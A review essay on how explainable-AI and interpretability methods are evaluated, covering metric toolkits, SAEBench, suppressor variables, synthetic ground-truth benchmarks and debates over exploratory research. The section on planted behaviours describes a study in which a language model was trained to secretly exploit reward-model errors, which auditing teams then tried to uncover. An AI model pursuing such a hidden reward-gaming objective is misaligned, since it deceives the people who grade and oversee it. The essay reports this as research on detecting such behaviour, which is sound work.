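Toolkits offer a partial remedy because they make many metrics easy to run, so readers can expect an author who reports only one to justify the choice. Quantus, by Hedström and colleagues, is a software package with 27 metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, lists six categories of Quantus metrics: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. Localisation metrics check whether the heatmap falls on the right object. Randomisation metrics check whether an explanation changes when the tester scrambles the model. Axiomatic metrics check whether an explanation follows formal rules,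 such as whether its scores add up to the right total.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also fixed most of the other choices. It supplies the datasets, the trained models and eleven metrics of faithfulness, stability and fairness. Fairness here means that explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. Anyone can submit a new method to a public leaderboard. The first release handled only tabular data and compared six attribution methods and a random control, which gives each feature an arbitrary importance.

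One of its metrics resembles a single step of the deletion test. It alters the features that an explanation rates as most important and measures how far the predicted probability moves. On home-equity credit data, the probability moved by an average of 0.076 for LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for the random control. Across all datasets and models, LIME was among the three best methods on this metric. On stability, however, LIME scored about as poorly as the random control, and integrated gradients came first. If LIME were proposed today, it could look excellent or terrible depending on which of the two results its authors reported. A leaderboard that includes both makes such selective reporting harder to hide.

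Running many metrics protects readers against authors who pick the most flattering one, but it does not make the metrics valid. If several deletion tests share a fault, their agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Someone also had to choose the eleven metrics and their settings. Authors who use a package such as Quantus can still run every metric and publish only some of the scores. A leaderboard prevents this only if it requires every score.

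### The equivalent for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who develop SAEs had an even narrower habit. Like Google DeepMind's team, most of them judged an improved SAE mainly by its reconstruction error at a given number of active directions. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this fails. An SAE with unlimited directions could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one direction active at a time, and still provide no insight into the model. SAEBench therefore has eight metrics:

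| Ability | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretation | How well a description of a direction predicts when the direction is active |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few directions identify a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment |
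| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How often a direction for a broad concept has gaps because narrower directions cover part of it |
| Separating concepts | Unlearning | Whether suppressing some directions removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Separating concepts | Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few directions stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
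| Separating concepts | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the directions for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| Separating concepts | RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact and spare related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |

The loss recovered is a fraction:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's normal prediction error, H₀ is its error when the tester sets the activations to zero, and H* is its error when the tester replaces them with the SAE's reconstruction. If H is 2, H₀ is 10 and H* is 2.4, the SAE has recovered 95 percent of the loss.

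In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages on which a direction is active and writes a description of the direction, such as "text about contract law". The testers then collect more passages, some that activate the direction to various degrees and some chosen at random. A second language model uses the description to predict which of these passages will activate the direction, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

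This is a kind of simulatability test, with a language model in place of the human participant and a single direction in place of the whole model. It takes little enough compute to run on many directions, but it only tests when a direction is active, so a description could get full marks even if the direction had no effect on the model's output. Vague descriptions may also score too highly. For example, "legal text" might do nearly as well as "contract law", because few random passages concern the law. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretation often fails to distinguish between SAE designs.

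Using the wider set of metrics, rather than reconstruction alone, changed the ranking of designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals, but at the usual numbers of active directions they came first on five of the eight metrics. Larger SAEs generally reconstructed activations better and got higher interpretation scores, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew.

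SAEBench is not a strictly neutral comparison, because Neel Nanda, who helped select its tests, also co-authored the work on Matryoshka SAEs. But a design that Karvonen and Rager had developed came sixth out of seven on reconstruction when few directions were active, so the tests did not simply favor their makers' own designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard but finds two of its metrics unfit for use.

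### Do the same properties matter for every purpose?

People who think tests should start from a purpose argue that a property may be vital for one use and irrelevant or harmful for another. Simplicity helps a rejected applicant who might want three reasons, but hinders an engineer who might want fifty while hunting for a fault. Agreement with human expectation may make an explanation easier to accept, but the engineer is looking for places where the model does something unexpected. Robustness can also be a hindrance when, for example, a bank's model treats two nearly identical applicants very differently. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs an explanation that shows this difference, and a smoothed explanation could hide it.

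Defenders of general properties accept that the importance of each property depends on how an explanation will be used. Dembinsky and colleagues call faithfulness "the foundation of the entire evaluation process", because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. They rank robustness and getting the same explanation from repeated runs next, followed by simplicity and plausibility, and treat speed and breadth of application as a bonus. But they accept that these weights vary by application, and that some properties may not matter at all in a given one. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to merge their metrics into one score, because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary.

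On this view, researchers can measure an explanation's general properties once, and each user can decide which results to look at. This is reasonable for simplicity or speed, but it works less well for faithfulness. Faithfulness is supposed to matter for every purpose that requires the truth, yet what counts as faithful depends partly on the tester's choices.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, meet this problem even though they compare attribution methods by axioms, which are exact properties that a method provably has or lacks. One axiom, completeness, requires the importance scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input. A proof of completeness holds for any dataset, so authors cannot cherry-pick the data, but somebody still has to choose the reference. If the bank compares an applicant with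 a person who has no income, her income may explain most of her score. If it compares her with the average customer, her income may explain almost nothing. Both attributions can be complete because each explains the difference from its own reference.

A method also cannot have every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no feature attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they infer that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. They propose a ten-item checklist so that authors at least report the assumptions behind their scores. Authors could justify those assumptions by the purpose of the explanation. For example, an applicant who wants to know why she did worse than successful applicants needs an explanation that uses successful applicants as the reference.

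Dembinsky and colleagues find that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, which weakens the argument that formal scores can weed out bad methods. They recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones, which does set a minimum. In the home-equity data, SHAP scored 0.045 against a minimum of 0.039, but the metric doesn't show whether a difference of that size would matter to credit applicants.

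## The view that explanations must be checked against known answers

A method can score well on dozens of general metrics even when nobody has defined a correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think the field has worked in the wrong order. They want researchers to ask users what they need to know, turn that need into a formal problem that defines a correct answer, and only then design a method. Researchers would next analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data with known correct answers. They would assess robustness and similar properties last.

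Most popular methods began as algorithms, without a definition of a correct explanation. The paper that introduced LIME, for instance, does not define which features LIME should highlight, so in practice a feature counts as important if LIME highlights it. Haufe and colleagues don't expect tests on real data to solve this problem. Real data don't come with known correct explanations, and experts who try to supply them may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern they don't know about.

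### A feature that helps without being informative

Their main evidence is a kind of input called a suppressor variable. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that blood pressure also has a baseline that depends on age. Call the disease-related part s and the baseline d. They are independent of each other, and a clinic records two features:

x₁ = s + d (the measured blood pressure)

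x₂ = d (the baseline for the patient's age)

The model has to predict s. The best model is

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

so x₂ gets a weight of −1, as large as the weight on x₁. On its own x₂ is useless for predicting s, but the model needs it. If s and d vary equally, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone leaves half the variance of s unexplained.

For a patient with s = 3 and d = 5, measured relative to an average of zero, x₁ is 8, x₂ is 5, and the model outputs 3. If a tester replaces x₂ with its average, the output rises to 8, so x₂ will count as important in a test that removes features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-feature problem. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

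Haufe's group counts this credit as an error. Under their criterion, the *statistical association property*, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Here x₂ has no such association, and a doctor who sees it highlighted might conclude that age is a sign of the disease. The same confusion can arise in hiring when an explanation gives a high score to an applicant's sex. The model may be exploiting that information or subtracting the effect of sex from another feature, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

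One method that passes is called Pattern. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in this example is s:

Cov(x₁, s) = Var(s)

Cov(x₂, s) = 0

But someone who asks what the model uses would call a score of zero for x₂ wrong. An engineer who believed it might delete the column, which would make the predictions much worse. Or suppose a clerk enters a baseline that is 2 too high. The prediction drops by 2, and an explanation that ignores x₂ can't account for the drop. If the patient really ages, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the prediction doesn't change. So whether the output depends on the baseline has two answers, one for a change in the patient and one for a change only in the record.

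Haufe and colleagues accept that there are several notions of correctness, and they mention a developer who wants to find and remove unused features. They also claim, though, that the association property is necessary for the purposes people usually have in mind, including the diagnosis of faulty models. That seems too strong, because the clerk's mistake is a fault that somebody might want to diagnose, and finding it requires the −1. (The property is also easy to satisfy. An explanation that gives every feature zero has it, and the group describes it as necessary but not sufficient.)

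*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) had already described a similar split among users of Shapley values. To divide credit among features, a Shapley method must work out what the model would output if only some of them were known. The *interventional* version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* version infers them from the known ones using correlations in the data.

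Chen and colleagues tried both the interventional and observational versions of the explanation on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model on real loans to predict default, then set hypothetical applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest. Following the interventional version's ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational version recovered more of the 40. They conclude that the right choice depends on whether the user cares about the particular model or the process behind the data.

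For the patient above, if s and d have the same distribution, the calculations give three different answers:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 8 | −5 |
| Observational Shapley values | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern (covariance divided by the variance of s) | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to the output of 3, while the third is on a different scale. Even the observational version, which is meant to be true to the data, gives the suppressor some credit, so it fails the criterion of Haufe's group. Anyone writing an answer key for this small problem therefore has to specify first what question the explanation is supposed to answer.

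### Shapes on noise and birds with removable parts

Two benchmarks from 2023 became templates for later work, and they get their known answers from different sources. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gets its answers from the data, which are generated images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains one or both of two block shapes, a T and an L, on a noisy background. The model has to sort the images into two classes, and the correct explanation is the set of pixels that make up the shapes.

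The task has four versions. In the simplest, the T always appears near the top left and the L near the bottom right, and the image is the sum of shape and background. Another version multiplies shape and background instead of adding them, and a third moves and rotates the shapes. The fourth puts both shapes in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it).

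The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing introduces suppressors by making nearby pixels resemble one another. A pixel beside the T contains no information about the class by itself, but it does contain information about the noise underneath the T, which the model can use to remove some of that noise from the shape.

Clark and colleagues used 40,000 images for each dataset and trained three types of model, from a simple linear one to a convolutional network. They compared 16 explanation methods with four controls that do not use the model: two edge-detection filters, random noise, and the image itself. One of their metrics is the share of importance that falls inside the shapes. Another measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shapes.

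Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as expected from the suppressor argument, and no method was best overall. On images with smoothed backgrounds, an edge filter scored higher than nearly all the explanation methods when the shapes moved and rotated, and also when both shapes were present, even though the convolutional network classified 100 percent of the test images correctly in both settings.

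The edge filter's high score counts against the explanation methods, but it also casts doubt on the benchmark. An edge filter is built to find sharp shapes on blurry backgrounds, like those in the test images. Because the filter uses no information about the model, its score shows that a method can do well on this test without explaining any model.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, later used the benchmark to test PatternLocal, a method that applies the covariance idea to the simple local models that LIME and similar methods fit. PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the harder tasks, but with moving shapes on smoothed backgrounds it did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. Haufe helped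 create the definition of the error, the benchmark and the new method, so this is a self-selected test, although the benchmark predates the method and anyone can run it. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against known answers from the same kind of data. This is fair to the competing methods, but a user with real data doesn't have those answers.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, took most of their answers from the model. They drew cartoon birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which allows 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of them as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Because the birds are computer-generated, a tester can draw the same scene again without the beak and record how far the model's score for the correct species falls:

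importance of the beak = f(image) − f(image without the beak)

This resembles the deletion test, but it needs no filler value because the new image shows what was behind the beak. The training images also included birds with missing parts, so this version avoids a serious fault of the ordinary deletion test, which gives the model images unlike those it was trained on.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. They scored each on whether it found all the relevant parts and no others, whether it ranked the parts correctly, and whether it could tell apart the evidence for two species. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods run on all three standard model types, but the order of the methods changed between model types. Every method was weak at ranking the parts.

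They also examined ProtoPNet, which explains its answer by matching patches of the new image to patches of training images. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 touched the same body part as their match, and 26.3 percent touched no part of a bird. A person can understand a match between two beaks, but matching a patch of empty background to a wing explains very little.

The known answers in FunnyBirds are still approximations. Removing one part at a time assumes that each part contributes separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for the real model. As in the deletion test, two parts that carry the same information can both look unimportant. BagNet, the model with the highest overall score, nearly satisfies the assumption because it analyses small patches of the image separately and adds up the results.

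Newer tests extend both designs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* turns the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and the silhouettes' outlines into time series, and adds a tabular task with three features. Its main similarity score is 1 when an explanation perfectly matches the known importances. Across nine methods, the best score was 0.380 on silhouettes and 0.522 on time series. LIME had the lowest score on silhouettes, at 0.293. But it ranked first there on another metric, which measures how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.932 on that metric, where guessing scores 0.5. Which method ranks first can therefore depend on the metric, even when the correct importances are known.

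*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and makes some of them very small to test methods that produce blurry heatmaps. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) returns to block shapes on smoothed noise to test whether removing correlations from the data beforehand reduces the credit that explanations give to suppressors. Researchers have also built artificial data with known directions for testing SAEs, and Haufe's group has developed a platform, EXACT, where others can run such benchmarks.

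### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Researchers can create a known answer by training a language model to have a particular habit, called a *planted behaviour*. They then check whether an explanation reveals it. The secret word that Activation Oracles had to recover is a small example. In an *auditing game*, one team plants the behaviour and another team, which doesn't know what it is, investigates the model with a permitted set of tools.

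The first large example came from Anthropic. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model the goal of pleasing reward models, which are the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They did this in two stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models. According to one of these, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.
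2. They trained the model to exploit some of the errors but not others.

The model also exploited errors that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of separate tricks. Without this evidence, Marks and colleagues could not have been confident that their answer key described the model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three discovered the hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective.

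The game is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective when they have enough access, but weaker evidence about the value of any single tool. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so comparing them with the fourth team can't separate the value of an SAE from the value of searching the documents. Measuring the SAE's contribution would require comparable teams that differ only in whether they have it. Four teams is also a very small sample. Marks and colleagues later studied eight techniques, but by then the investigators knew the answer, which makes relevant clues easier to recognise.

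An auditing game has a practical advantage over the image benchmarks because very different tools can compete in it. A heatmap can't be compared pixel by pixel with a paragraph of text, but an investigator can use either one to reach a statement such as "the model adds chocolate to please its graders". However, somebody has to judge whether a vaguer statement, such as "the model has odd tastes in recipes", counts as finding the objective. A team might also discover a real fault that nobody planted and get no credit for it. AuditBench, a later collection of models with planted behaviours, allows many more trials than a single game, but it is uncertain whether tools that find planted behaviours will also find ones that arise by accident.

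### Who decides what the right answer is?

Critics object that whoever builds the data also chooses which answers count. In the XAI-TRIS task with both shapes, for example, the class depends on whether the shapes have the same sign. A pixel inside the T is equally likely to be positive or negative in either class, so on its own it has no association with the class. By a strict reading of the association property, an explanation that highlights the T is therefore wrong. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are associated with the target "by construction". That is sensible, since the class obviously depends on the shapes, but it means they relied on their knowledge of the task, rather than the formal definition, to decide which answer was correct.

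*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) also points out that known answers about a dataset do not guarantee that the model learned what the builder put there. If a network recognises the T by one corner, an explanation that highlights only that corner describes the network correctly but is incomplete according to the answer key. Clark and colleagues anticipated this, and their metric, which measures the share of importance inside the shapes, does not penalise such an explanation. But if a model relied on something outside the shapes, a tester could not tell whether the model or the method was at fault. Testers can instead take the answers from a model simple enough to read, such as a linear one, but explanation methods exist mainly for models that nobody can read.

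Benchmark builders can be more certain of the known answer if only one feature predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes adding a mark to natural images and reassigning their labels. If only the mark predicts the new label, an accurate model must be using it. When the original image content also predicts the label, there is no standard answer for how much credit each should get.

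FunnyBirds takes the answers from the model's own behaviour, which deals with the question of what the model learned, but the builder still chooses which change to make. In the tabular task of the 2026 framework, a feature's importance is the change in the model's output when that feature drops by one step out of a hundred. The gradient method measures almost the same thing, since it calculates how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. We therefore learn little about gradients from its score of 0.980, even though the next method scored only 0.784.

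Some older benchmarks were more closely tied to one method. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) started from known equations, such as one for approving a loan, but converted the answers into LIME's format by running the last steps of LIME on them. They then used the converted answers to evaluate LIME. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) went further and used LIME's explanations to verify its answer key. A method's good score means very little if the same method was used to verify the answer key.

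A more basic objection, made in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that if the true explanation of a model were available, it would itself be a good explanation and nobody would need a method to produce one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), proposes an evaluation that doesn't use ideal explanations. The objection is right about the models people care about, but methods can still be tested on artificial models whose true explanations are known, just as engineers calibrate a scale with known weights before using it on unknown ones.

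Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition of correctness captures what users want. They suggest that people from several disciplines and professions, including those who will use the explanations, should agree on the definition. They also say that artificial data can only partly validate a method, because no benchmark covers every real situation.

Their best reply is that a failure can be decisive even when a success is not. Suppose the developers of a method claim that every feature it highlights is associated with the target. The two-feature example refutes this claim, however artificial it is, because the method highlights x₂, which is not associated with the target. The developers can then withdraw the claim, or restrict it to data without suppressors and explain how a user would recognise such data. A method that handles the example correctly still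 needs to be tested on harder ones.

Readers can also inspect a published answer key. Anyone who reads the formula for the tabular task can see that it favours gradients, and can rerun the test with larger steps to see how much of the 0.980 remains.

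## The view that understanding can advance without benchmarks

Some researchers would rather not score explanations against one another, or at least not yet. Freiesleben and König think part of the work is conceptual and has to come before measurement. Many researchers who study the internals of neural networks expect their work to prove useful later, and worry that early targets would distort it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to make scoring unnecessary by using models that people can understand.

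### Concepts before measurement

Freiesleben and König deny that every paper needs a human study, mainly because experiments with people can show which explanation works best for a particular person but not what counts as an explanation in the first place. They regard that as a question for conceptual analysis and mathematics. They also argue, on practical grounds, that researchers need some theory of what they are looking for before they start testing, because the number of possible explanations is unlimited.

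Suppose a program sees a bank's decision about an applicant but not the bank's model, and writes a fluent paragraph defending the decision. Participants in a study might well prefer this paragraph to an accurate list of importance scores. Freiesleben and König would exclude it before the study began because they would consider it a justification rather than an explanation: it gives good reasons for the decision, but these may not be the actual reasons.

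Freiesleben and König describe XAI as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose researchers still disagree about its basic concepts, language and standards. They think researchers must argue these out before settling into routine problem-solving. If everyone adopts a benchmark too early, researchers could stop debating these disagreements before resolving them.

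Without benchmarks, researchers would be left with qualitative evaluation, which can still expose a method's failures. For example, a researcher who watches a developer use a debugging tool may see her chase the wrong bug for an hour. Returning to hand-picked, attractive heatmaps would not expose such failures.

Conceptual work can settle a point without a benchmark score. In the two-feature example of a suppressor variable, a few lines of algebra were enough to show that a highlighted feature may have no association with the target. But algebra can't show that a method is useful, and Freiesleben and König don't claim it can. They reject the reply that the purpose of an explanation method is just knowledge, at least until the field has an accepted definition of explanation. They also want researchers to modify conceptually sound tools that fail to guide people in experiments, so their argument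 justifies postponing a test but not skipping it.

### Curiosity and early targets

David Bau, whose lab studies the insides of neural networks, answered Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Galileo. In Bau's account, Galileo improved the newly invented spyglass in 1609 and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

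A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time, so his curiosity was not idle. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story also supports the case for tests, because the senators could check the spyglass by waiting for the ships to arrive. Galileo's instrument had therefore passed a test with known answers before he used it where nobody could check. Researchers exploring neural networks often lack this assurance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of tool, including SAEs, can produce plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks.

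One reader of Google DeepMind's announcement made a point like Bau's about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. Such examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Interpretability has a few successes of its own. Orgad and colleagues say the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it pick up patterns from its prompt, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. But they also cite an analysis of how other researchers cite interpretability papers, which found that most citations do not credit the papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

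*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals, then have to compete with methods such as prompting that skip it. If early targets decide which research survives, they may favor work that wins this comparison over work that produces understanding. The 2021 description of how language models store facts would have failed such a test because it recommended no action. The model-editing methods that grew out of it might then have come later or not at all.

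Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares this understanding to using a debugger. A programmer who makes a faulty program print a few values learns only a little from each run, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding a model's mechanism could likewise let researchers distinguish an honest model from a scheming one when both behave the same way. Gao also argues that future models will differ from today's, and that researchers who don't know why a safety technique works won't know when it is about to stop working.

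Gao still wants measurement, however, and proposes stricter tests of understanding than the usual ones. In one, researchers describe when each internal feature is active, simulate the features' activity from those descriptions, and replace the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the descriptions are right, the model should work as well as before. Automated interpretation in SAEBench lacks the replacement step.

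Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Progress means moving to stricter tests, but this creates an incentive problem because a team that adopts one may do much more work for a result that looks no more impressive than the last. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

The main example of progress concerns *circuits*, small sets of a model's internal parts that together produce one behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. With 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out a whole type of layer. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

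Gao's team tests a circuit by setting every part of the model outside it to that part's average activity and checking whether the model still behaves as before. The result depends on the text used to compute the average. If researchers average only over sentences from the task, and a name comes next in all of them, the parts they meant to switch off still carry the information that a name comes next, which makes the circuit look more complete than it is. Gao's team avoids this by averaging over the model's whole range of training text. Gao acknowledges that the comparison with the 2022 work is not quite fair, because the team trains new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

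A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal makes sense. The commenter argues that AI models absorb much of the world's detail, more than any human can hold. Even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate it. If Gao would settle for answers that are only more robust than those of other approaches, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

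### When an exploratory finding is wrong

If exploratory researchers don't have to outperform other methods on a benchmark, there should at least be some other test they can fail. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, judges the field by whether its findings last, and argues that none has after some fifteen years and millions of dollars. That may be a fair way to judge a field's record, but researchers learn of a mistake only after they have built on it.

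Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, thinks this has happened. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If networks do this, researchers have to separate the concepts stored in each neuron before studying them, and SAEs are a popular way to try.

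In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata called it a misreading to say that the network had hidden the car feature among the dog neurons. If it had, later neurons should read the feature back out, and none does. The original paper showed only this one circuit, and Cammarata knows of no second published example. The idea still helped convince much of the field.

Cammarata now argues that people can study most neurons directly. A famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's report in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, and now 99 to 100 percent were. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles"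 have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles.)

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats such growth as a single job with offshoots. That is plausible here, but a generous enough judge could connect almost any two things, which would make the claim impossible to disprove. Cammarata also warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score, and included a rough figure only because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

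Other researchers are divided. *Media Monitor* reports enthusiastic reactions to the essay, but also that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. That figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, since someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the network combines them.

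Both the old interpretation and the new one make predictions that could turn out false. Anyone who believed in the hidden car feature could have looked for the later neurons that use it, without a leaderboard or a user study. An exploratory paper could therefore state what observation would refute its explanation and whether its authors looked for it. Including a second example would also help.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the new claim within weeks in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They compared neurons with random directions and evaluated written descriptions of what neurons do. They also kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a language model at each step, leaving one always-active component untouched, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

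That result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9 percent rise and counted the neurons each needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Tracing a single prediction therefore means reading far more neurons in a large model, though this doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job.

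In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron's triggers look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

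People who favour practical tests accept that researchers should be free to explore, but want the findings checked. Orgad and colleagues write that they do not disagree with Bau, and ask only that the field keep track of what its insights make possible. The commenter who doubts Gao's goal still wants most of the research being done in its name to continue. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's team, denies that the team now does only applied work. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity if they later check what they find on a proxy task. Nanda wants this check because "it's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research".

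### Models simple enough to read

Gao's team and Cammarata both got some of their clearest results by training a different network from the one that had been hard to understand. Rudin goes much further and asks why anyone needs the hard one. Suppose a bank uses this scorecard:

score = 2 × (income above 30,000 euros) + 1 × (no missed payments) − 2 × (debt above 20,000 euros)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant with a high income, no missed payments and a high debt scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the bank rejects her. Without the high debt, she would have scored 3. The scoring rule is both the model and its explanation, so there is no difference between the two for a faithfulness test to measure.

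In an interview (Scallan 2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*), Rudin answers the usual objection to simple models by saying that they are no less accurate than complex ones for many high-stakes problems, such as loan decisions and predictions of criminal risk, because the data are so noisy. If two applicants have identical records and only one repays, no model can predict both outcomes from the records, and a complicated model may fit accidents of the training data. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, noise allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones.

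She also draws on the *Rashomon effect*, the fact that many different models often fit the same data equally well. A large collection of good models is likely to include some simple ones. The effect also means that a single model may reveal little about which features matter. Suppose a bank finds three equally accurate scorecards. All three use debt, two use income, and none uses postcode, so whether income matters depends on which scorecard the bank picks. If the bank rejects an applicant because of her income, that explanation is true, but she could reasonably ask why the bank didn't use the scorecard that ignores income.

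Rudin came to this view while working on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison. Her black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and helped to find faults in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. This is good evidence that experts can correct a model they can read, but weaker evidence that readable models are more accurate, because the data also improved and might have helped a black box too.

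Rudin's approach still relies on benchmarks, but these measure prediction. Someone has to check that the scorecard is about as accurate as the more complicated model, and correct answers exist for that check because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid.

Readers may also misunderstand a readable model. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as separate from faithfulness, since an accurate explanation may be unusable. A list of 400 rules is an obvious example, but a short formula can also mislead. The clinic's model in the suppressor example, f(x) = x₁ − x₂, is easy to read, but a doctor could still conclude from the second term that age is a sign of the disease. A readable model therefore needs a test of whether its intended readers draw the right conclusions. The engineers at Con Edison passed a demanding version of this test when they found real faults.

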